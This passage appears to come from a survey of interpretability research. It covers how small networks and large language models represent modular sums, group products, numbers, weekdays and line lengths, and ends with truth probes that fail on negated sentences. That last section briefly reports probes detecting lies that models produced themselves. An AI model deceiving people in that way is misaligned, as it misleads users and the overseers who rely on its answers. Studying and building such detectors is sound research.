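In the last row, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. A prime modulus has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close, and extra circles help with these. The main circles in Zhong's pizza network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. When the inputs differ by 26, the extra factor is only 0.03 on the first circle but 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two. The network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. The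 clock network needed only three circles to get 100%.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a small change to the embedding of a affects an output score with how the same change to the embedding of b affects it. The pizza algorithm starts by adding the two embeddings, so the effects are identical. The clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The average similarity was 99.37% in the pizza network and 33.36% in the clock network.

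*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of this score among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if only the difference matters and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

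A good fit to the clock formula would not have shown that the network was using the pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network, the clock formula still explained about 75% of the variance in its outputs, compared with 99% for the pizza formula. The best-fitting clock formula explains about 81% of the variance in an ideal pizza's scores, because the extra factor in the pizza formula averages 2/π over a full cycle and its square averages 1/2, which gives (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) ≈ 0.81.

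Ablations have a similar weakness. Deleting everything except the main frequencies from an ideal pizza's output replaces the varying factor with its average. The result is a clock's output, which can be more accurate than the original, so an ablation that improves performance does not show that the network computed a clock. The 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues reported is better evidence, since an ideal pizza could not exceed about 81%.

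Even the circles are less common than the first results suggested. Zhong and colleagues found clearly circular embeddings in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left those arrangements for future work.

### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five items, called S₅. A network trained on S₅ receives two rearrangements and must identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

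*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all such groups. It uses *representations* in the mathematical sense, which is unrelated to representations in neural networks. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues had found. According to the paper, a network looks up the matrices of its two inputs and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse matrix of each possible answer and adds up the diagonal entries of each product. This sum is largest for the correct answer.

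The evidence for the S₅ network resembled the evidence for modular addition. Its embeddings filled only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, the number that two of the group's representations require. Removing the larger representation's matrix product from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that one neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, each shared by a block of rearrangements. These blocks were *cosets*, which are made by combining every element of a smaller group with one fixed element. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move item 5 to position 1 form a coset. Stander and colleagues then found the same pattern in almost every neuron.

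To see how such a neuron works, suppose the first rearrangement moves item 5 to position i, and the second moves whatever is in position j to position 1. Together they move item 5 to position 1 only if i = j. The neuron adds two numbers:

| Position (i or j) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the first rearrangement (i) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number from the second rearrangement (j) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

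The sum is zero exactly when i = j. The neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to tell the two cases apart. Together, the 25 combinations of item and position identify any of the 120 rearrangements. This method needs no matrix multiplication.

The Fourier transform extends to groups like S₅, with representations in place of frequencies. A function that is constant on cosets can have nonzero components at only some of the representations, so cosets could partly explain the sparsity that Chughtai and colleagues had seen. The spectrum therefore could not show whether the network used representations or cosets.

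Interventions also failed to settle whether the coset explanation was correct. Stander and colleagues ran a series of them, and the results agreed with the explanation. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results again supported it.

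### Testing an explanation by proving accuracy

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should help to prove that the network is accurate, and do so faster than trying every input. They turned an explanation into a proof in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate a minimum for the lead that the correct answer has over every other answer in the idealised network.
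3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could change that lead.
4. Count the inputs where the minimum lead is larger than the maximum change. The real network must get all of these right.

For example, if the correct answer leads by at least 5 and the real network can change the lead by at most 3, the network's output is certain to be correct. If the change could be as large as 8, the proof doesn't guarantee a correct output for that input.

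Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network, although all of them were fully accurate. Chughtai and colleagues' account didn't explain how the hidden layer multiplies matrices, and neither earlier explanation alone gave a useful guarantee.

Their own explanation combines the two. For the representation that S₅ networks learn most often, apart from a simple one-dimensional one, it uses five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Every rearrangement of the five items permutes these vectors. Each neuron uses a pair of vectors, and the network needs neurons for all 25 pairs. The values a neuron receives from one input fit this description if and only if they come from a single representation and are constant on cosets. Both earlier groups had therefore described individual neurons correctly,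 but neither had explained how the neurons work together.

The new explanation also accounts for Chughtai and colleagues' finding that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size. The rarer one needs at least ten arrows, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

This explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. About half the networks got guarantees near 100%, and the rest got 0%. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing pairs of arrows. Among the 55 networks without such defects, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs showed that the researchers did not yet understand some networks, even though these networks had passed the earlier tests for both representations and cosets.

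A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against one, because researchers have to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic about cosets. The method has also only been shown here on networks with a single hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs.

### One algorithm or one geometry

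Two studies from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are less different than they appeared. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. Each remainder picks out a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and the correct answer is the only number in all of the cosets. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use this method when the modulus has suitable factors.

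Early results supported this idea, but often only one of a network's frequencies matched an exact coset. McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the neurons that used such a frequency and those that used the others, so they dropped the requirement that cosets be exact. Modulo 12, a wave of frequency 4 has the same value at 0, 3, 6 and 9, which form a coset. Modulo 11, no such coset exists, but the wave at the start of this section has similar values at these numbers (0.64, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.67). It is positive at 8, 0, 3, 6, 9 and 1, which are neighbours if you count in steps of three. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different approximate coset, and combining a few frequencies singles out the answer.

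This account predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments on clock networks, pizza networks and simpler architectures confirmed it. But the sparse spectrum depends on the architecture, since networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency.

The account covers both the clock and pizza algorithms because it doesn't specify how a network computes each step. It identifies what the two have in common but doesn't show that their computations are the same. It may also extend to other groups. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues found exact and approximate cosets in networks trained to combine rotations and reflections of a polygon.

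Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the two algorithms more directly. They studied all the neurons of one frequency together, looking at the values that enter the hidden layer before it replaces negative numbers with zero. If A and B are the angles of the two inputs, each neuron receives roughly cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ), where φ and ψ are shifts that the network learned. When the two shifts are equal, this becomes

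(cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ.

Every neuron then receives a weighted sum of the same two numbers, cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The group of neurons therefore fills a two-dimensional disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the group needs four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, so the clock network contained the same disc as the pizza network. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks with either kind of attention. Networks trained to receive the two embeddings side by side, instead of added or mixed by attention, formed a torus. They conclude that the pure clock, which would place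 the combined inputs on a circle at this stage, is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

This result corrects the description of the clock network's hidden layer, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance depend on the whole path from the embeddings to the output, and two networks can both have a disc in the hidden layer but differ elsewhere. Whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much of that path the description has to cover.

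## Numbers stored as digits and circles, not as a line

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where numbers have sizes and do not wrap around at a modulus, so a natural assumption is that they store a number as a *magnitude*, a position along one direction in activation space. On this assumption, 822 would sit just below 823, and 12 far below both. The first probes seemed to confirm this.

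In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number, because the raw values cover too wide a range. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better. Adding the probe's direction to Mistral's activations made the model give a larger answer in up to 73% of cases.

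However, at every layer the probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. The correlation could be strong despite these errors because the numbers covered such a wide range. If numbers of two to ten digits are equally common, the digit count alone explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. A probe that explained 99.9% would still typically be about 20% off. So the probes showed that the activations contain a number's rough size, but not a value precise enough to add.

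Zhu and colleagues also found some evidence that the model doesn't store numbers as magnitudes. Mistral processes numbers one digit at a time. While the model computed 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activations at a single digit of 5678 with those from a run where the first number was 9999. Patching the 6 gave 7212, the correct answer to 5978 + 1234. The patch changed only that digit's contribution to the sum, although probes at a digit's position could decode the value of all the digits up to that point.

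### Errors that follow the digits

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make. Suppose the correct answer to a sum is 823. If a model stores the number as a slightly noisy magnitude, it should make errors such as 822 or 825. A model that stores each digit separately should sometimes get one digit wrong and answer 723 or 833, which are further from 823 in value but differ from it in only one digit.

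When Llama 3 8B was given 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, and often not the last one. When the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time if the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it stored each number as a noisy magnitude, comparing 121 with 122 should be much harder than comparing 121 with 921.

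Llama 3 reads every number from 0 to 999 as a single *token* (the unit of text a model processes), so the input format does not explain these errors. But the errors don't show where in the model the digits arise, because a model could store magnitudes and still make digit errors when it writes out the answer.

Levy and Geva trained *circular probes* to look for stored digits. Each probe computes two weighted sums, which should equal the cosine and sine of an angle that is 36° times the digit. For 823, the three angles should be 288°, 72° and 108°. The probes got every digit right for 91% of unseen numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for the digits in other bases usually scored 20% or less, though base 5 did somewhat better. A probe that placed the whole value on a single circle with 2,000 positions scored below 1%.

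The single circle's low score is weaker evidence for decimal digits than it looks, because with 2,000 positions its angle must be accurate to within 0.09°, while a decimal digit needs only 18°. Base 10's lead over bases 9 and 11 is better evidence, because all three need about the same precision.

Levy and Geva then tested whether the model uses the circles. Moving a point to the opposite side of its circle should add 5 to the digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. They made this edit in layer 3 of Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "823 + 0 =", where flipping the tens digit should produce 873. The answer was exactly right in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the units and hundreds. About half the answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. Edits along a magnitude direction to produce a specific number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

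The digit circles therefore affect the output, but most flips failed. Levy and Geva also had to magnify the flipped component by a factor of 19, because they assumed the model might hold other copies of the number. They leave open what those copies would look like.

The choice of layer matters in experiments like this. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined Gemma 2 2B's activations just before the model answered, and found digits arranged in a circle in layer 25 but not clearly separated in layer 15. A circle in such a late layer could reflect the digit the model is about to write. Levy and Geva's flips in layer 3 avoid this problem.

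### Circles for weekdays and months

Levy and Geva took the circular probe from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, who had developed a way to find such shapes without choosing a concept first. Their method relies on how a sparse autoencoder handles a circle. Two dictionary entries could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for most points, and training penalises that. The SAE therefore tends to learn many entries that point to different parts of the circle. Engels and colleagues used this in three steps:

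1. Group dictionary entries whose directions are similar.
2. Rebuild the activations using only the entries in one group.
3. Plot the rebuilt activations along the directions in which they vary most, and look for a shape.

One of 1,000 groups from the language model GPT-2 arranged the days of the week in order around a circle. Others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

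A two-dimensional plot may show only two ordinary features side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler parts in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are. Or they may never be active together, like features for different dog breeds. Two scores measure how close a feature comes to splitting:

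- **The separability index** uses mutual information, which measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. The index is the lowest value over all rotations of the axes. It is zero if the coordinates are independent at some angle.
- **The mixture index** is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. It is high if one part of the feature is usually switched off.

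An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Seven weekdays evenly spaced on a circle meet both criteria, because no rotation makes the coordinates independent and no line passes through more than two of the points. But four equally common seasons on a circle would fail, because the right rotation puts them at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the coordinates are independent. Under this test, the seasons would count as two yes-or-no features, even if the model used them as a cycle. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and do not depend on interventions.

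On a score that combined both indices, the weekday, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Combining the indices differently moved the month group down to 105th. The researchers had already picked out these three groups by eye, and they do not know why they found so few other interpretable shapes. There may be few multidimensional features, or most of them may have more than two dimensions.

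The interventions are stronger evidence. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues replaced Monday's point on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle can also represent times between the days' points, since Mistral placed "very early on Monday" nearer to Sunday. But GPT-2 also has a circle and solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a circle is not enough to do the task.

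### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the magnitude and the circles in one description. They ran the language model GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360, and a Fourier transform of its activations showed strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the direction of greatest variation was also close to a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine values: a itself, plus

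cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix. To test it, they patched the activation that the formula predicts for a number into a run with a different number. Patching in the real activation raises the model's score for the correct answer, and the table shows what share of that increase the helix and other approximations achieved.

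| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix does better than the nine directions in which the activations vary most. Its success isn't just due to the formula being flexible enough to fit anything, because a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. For division and multiplication, the helix does worse than the nine directions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may use some additional structure for these tasks.

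The helix and the digit circles represent the tens differently. On Levy and Geva's tens circle, 20 and 29 share a point because both have the tens digit 2. On a circle with period 100, every number has its own point, with 20 at 72° and 29 at 104.4°. But the digit experiments cannot be used to distinguish the two. A linear probe can rotate the period-100 circle back by 16.2°, which puts every number from 20 to 29 within 18° of the correct point for the digit 2. Flipping the period-100 circle adds 50, which changes the tens digit by 5, just as flipping the tens circle does. A direct test would have to check whether 20 and 29 have the same representation of their tens.

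The helix account also does not explain the central step of addition. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the clock algorithm but could not isolate the multiplication it requires. The pizza algorithm, found in the small networks in the previous section, also starts with circles for the inputs and ends with one for the sum, so the helices alone do not show which algorithm GPT-J uses.

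Most of these experiments use short arithmetic prompts, but *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extracted number representations from about 700,000 natural-language contexts. It also found that, on synthetic sums, probes trained on one layer generalise to others, which suggests that a model keeps numbers in a similar format across layers.

### Months added in base 10

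*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The weekday and month circles suggest an obvious alternative, turning August's point halfway round the circle to February, but the model doesn't use it.

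They first found that the model combines the month and the offset in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. If the model rotated along the month circle, the circle should be there. Probes found it at the word "August" throughout the network, but at the last token they did not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The probes searched only the five directions of greatest variation, so they could have missed a fainter circle.

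Patching gave clearer evidence. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In reverse, patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14. Two questions whose answer was March produced different numbers if their sums differed, such as 3 and 15. The patched model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and it never answered with a month. Even when the model got a question such as "twenty months after October" wrong, patching often showed that it had computed the correct sum.

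The mechanism relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. They fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but no group has a period of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

This result changes the interpretation of the circles but does not contradict the experiments of Engels and colleagues. They replaced the point for the input day or month, which showed that the model reads the input from a circle, but not that it adds by moving around the circle. They also tested Mistral 7B, which Feucht and colleagues did not, so that model might still add by rotation.

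Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the earlier study, recovered many of the same neurons by a different method in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the model's predictions for arithmetic prompts, and the top 40 included between 60.7% and 93.3% of the neurons found earlier. They also searched ten million prompts without specifying a task in advance and found a group of eight addition neurons in layers 18 and 19. These neurons also affect predictions in ordinary prose. After "43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model predicts "three", but without these neurons it predicts "four".

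Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 to February. They also had to amplify the periodic features tenfold to steer the answers, so other information about the sum may remain in the activations. The 28 neurons do worst when both numbers are large, which suggests the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line of text along a twisting curve, even though a count that never wraps around should be the best case for a magnitude. The model has to track this count to predict where the line will break in text with a fixed line width. A linear probe for the count explained 98.5% of the variance after the first layers, but capturing 95% of the variation in the average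 activations for counts from 1 to 150 took six dimensions.

A linear probe can succeed on such a curve because the curve rises like a spiral staircase, and the probe measures the height and ignores the turns. Claude uses the turns for two purposes, one of which is to tell neighbouring counts apart. If 150 counts were evenly spaced on a line from zero, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, and a network that keeps its activations at similar lengths would blur the differences between counts. On a curve, neighbouring counts can stay distinct without their vectors getting longer.

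The other purpose is to compare the count with the line width, so that the model can detect when the line is nearly full. Attention heads compare two vectors by multiplying their coordinates and adding the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, this sum would grow with both. With curves, a head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the sum largest just before the line is full.

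Gurnee and colleagues edited the curve and confirmed that the model uses it. Removing the six dimensions mainly hurt line-break prediction, and replacing the activation with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

The researchers started with the wrong concepts. They trained one-dimensional regression probes, did not know they should distinguish the character count from the line width, and looked for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They made progress only after examining features learned without labels by a method related to the SAE. One feature was active when the line had 35 to 55 characters, and another when it had 45 to 65. Ten of these overlapping features covered the range, which suggested a continuous curve. It is still unknown how the model works out the line width from several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made of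 several tokens.

### Was the magnitude account false?

Models do store magnitude. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) read the logarithm of a number from Mistral 7B across decimal and scientific notation. This explained over 99.8% of the variance, but the paper attributes this close fit to overfitting on very specific prompt formats. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Differences in the logarithm explained 55% to 63% of the variation in these distances, while differences in digit count explained 8% to 15%.

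That comparison does not rule out digit circles, because how many digits a number has is different from what those digits are. Apart from 15, every number above 9 in Cacioli's set ends in zero, so the test could hardly detect a circle for the units digit.

It is less clear how much the models use magnitude. At an early layer of a Llama model, Cacioli found that pushing along the magnitude direction shifted the answers to comparison questions by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of random directions. At the layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the push had little more effect than a random one. For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the real activation's effect, and removing the line from it lowered this only to 82%. But removing the line leaves some information about size, because the period-100 circle also arranges numbers below 100 in order.

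Error patterns suggest that whether a model treats numbers as magnitudes depends on the task. Cacioli asked models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75.2% of the time when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5%, and 89.2% when it was three times as large. This is the pattern we would expect if the model were comparing noisy estimates of magnitude. When both numbers were written in digits, Llama was almost always right.

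The magnitude account therefore describes only part of what models store. It is probably false as an explanation of exact addition, because the magnitudes researchers have read out are too imprecise and the models' errors follow the digits.

Circles are also an incomplete account of how models represent numbers. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) learned a set of 22 directions in Gemma4-12B that control its answers to sums. The half that best matched periodic features produced only 23% of the full set's effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured Gemma at layer 43 of 48, so periodic features could matter more in its earlier layers.

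Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and Juan and colleagues found 13 dimensions that carry the number without affecting the digit the model is about to write. When two answers had the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping their values in these dimensions left the first digit unchanged but produced the other answer's second digit in 77.6% of cases. The model had computed the second digit before writing the first, and stored it in a form that the periodic features found in earlier models mostly do not describe.

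## Truth probes that fail on negated sentences

A probe for truth would be more useful than one for digits. Language models sometimes give false answers to questions they answer correctly in other contexts. If a probe could detect from the activations whether a model treats a statement as true, people could catch such answers without checking every fact.

The first results were encouraging. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They trained probes, which were small neural networks, to separate the true statements from the false ones using a language model's activations. They trained the probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth to check that the probes had not learned something specific to one topic.

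Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30B and added a seventh set of statements, about capital cities. Their probes correctly classified 69% to 97% of the statements on the held-out topic, depending on the topic and layer, but few of the statements contained the word "not".

### Accuracy below chance

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements about science and companies, which gave sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would get 50% right.

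| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Science, negated | Other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, negated | All topics, plus negated company statements | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Other topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | Other topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
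| Companies, negated | All topics, plus negated science statements | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Without negated sentences in the training data, five of the six probes did worse than chance. Adding negated sentences from the other topic helped only a little, even though the probes had now also seen the affirmative version of every test sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data. It could be "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" or "found in textbooks". A probe for any of these would have done well on the original statements.

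An accuracy of 37% is more informative than one of 50%, because reversing every answer would give 63%. As in Othello, such consistent errors suggest that a second variable matters, in this case whether the sentence contains a negation.

### A direction that flips with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

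average for sentences of that polarity + τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

The general direction t_G separates true from false sentences, both affirmative and negated. Along t_P, negation reverses the order of true and false sentences. The product τp resembles the product of signs that gave a disc's colour in Othello, except that these models also have a direction for the product.

| Sentence | Truth τ | Polarity p | Product τp |
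|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product is the truth value the sentence would have without "not". In the table, it is +1 whenever the sentence mentions Paris and France together. A probe along t_P might therefore detect only that the two names belong together.

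In affirmative sentences, τ and τp are always equal, so a probe trained only on these sentences cannot separate them. It points along t_G + t_P. Suppose that t_G and t_P are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.2. The probe's signal for a true sentence, compared with the average for its polarity, is then

- affirmative: (t_G + t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = 1² + 1.2² = 2.44
- negated: (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 1² − 1.2² = −0.44

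The negative signal means that the probe scores true negated sentences lower than false ones. If t_P had length 0.8 instead, the signals would be 1.64 for affirmative sentences and 0.36 for negated ones. Both are positive, so the same probe would work on both kinds of sentence. A probe along t_G alone gives a signal of 1 for both, whatever the length of t_P.

Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. They trained a classifier on both affirmative and negated sentences to isolate t_G. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, it classified 94% of simple statements correctly. It also got 95% right in scenarios where the model itself produced lies, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. An earlier version of the paper reported 82% for these scenarios.

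The general direction, t_G, could still mix truth with another feature. In a discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether t_G might combine truth with something like "true, unless the text is in French". A probe trained on English would then fail in French, just as the earlier probes had failed on negation. Bürger replied that nobody can rule this out, because nobody can test every change in the data. But t_G also worked on new topics, new types of statement and the model's own lies, which is evidence against a mixture.

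Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the reversal in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. The direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements.

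Vicidomini also recovered t_P without telling the method which sentences were negated. The method takes pairs of sentences that differ in one word and in truth value, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracts one activation from the other. The differences point along t_G + t_P for affirmative pairs and t_G − t_P for negated pairs. With equal numbers of each and the lengths from the example above, the singular value along t_P is 1.2 times the one along t_G, so t_P is the strongest direction. In Qwen, the strongest direction closely matched t_P (a cosine of 0.959, where 1 means the same direction). A spectrum check can therefore reveal the second variable before anyone thinks of it, but only if the data include negated sentences.

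### The layer, the model and the prompt

The two-direction model predicts a reversal only where t_P is longer than t_G. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the reversal depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated versions. The AUC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, but the probes transferred well in the middle layers.

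At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage. The pattern would make sense if the model first represented which names belong together and applied the "not" later.

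In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had instead attributed the failures to the models' limited capability. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The probes could not have created this structure, because on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights they reached AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 on a topic where they scored 1.0 on the trained model.

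Capability may well matter, but Bao and colleagues tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong at that layer in the instruction-tuned version of the model. A probe trained on affirmative sentences should score close to chance on negated ones there, so some of the failures could have come from the choice of layer.

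Other logical forms also affect how well truth probes transfer. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements transferred to pairs joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" on three of the topics. Poulis and colleagues found a sharper limit with sentences that required the model to count, such as a statement that exactly two of the listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The information was in the activations, but the first probe's direction did not capture it. With two cities, the model can check each one separately instead of counting.

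Probe results also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probe directions became almost perpendicular to those found without it. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple factual statements without the question but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with it.

### Probes trained without truth labels

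If human labels lead a probe to the wrong feature, leaving them out might help. Collin Burns and colleagues tried this in 2022 with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. The probe does not learn which one is true. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each, here called q₁ and q₂, and training minimises

(1 − q₁ − q₂)² + min(q₁, q₂)².

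The first term requires the two numbers to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. Burns and colleagues often got over 80% accuracy with this method, though only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

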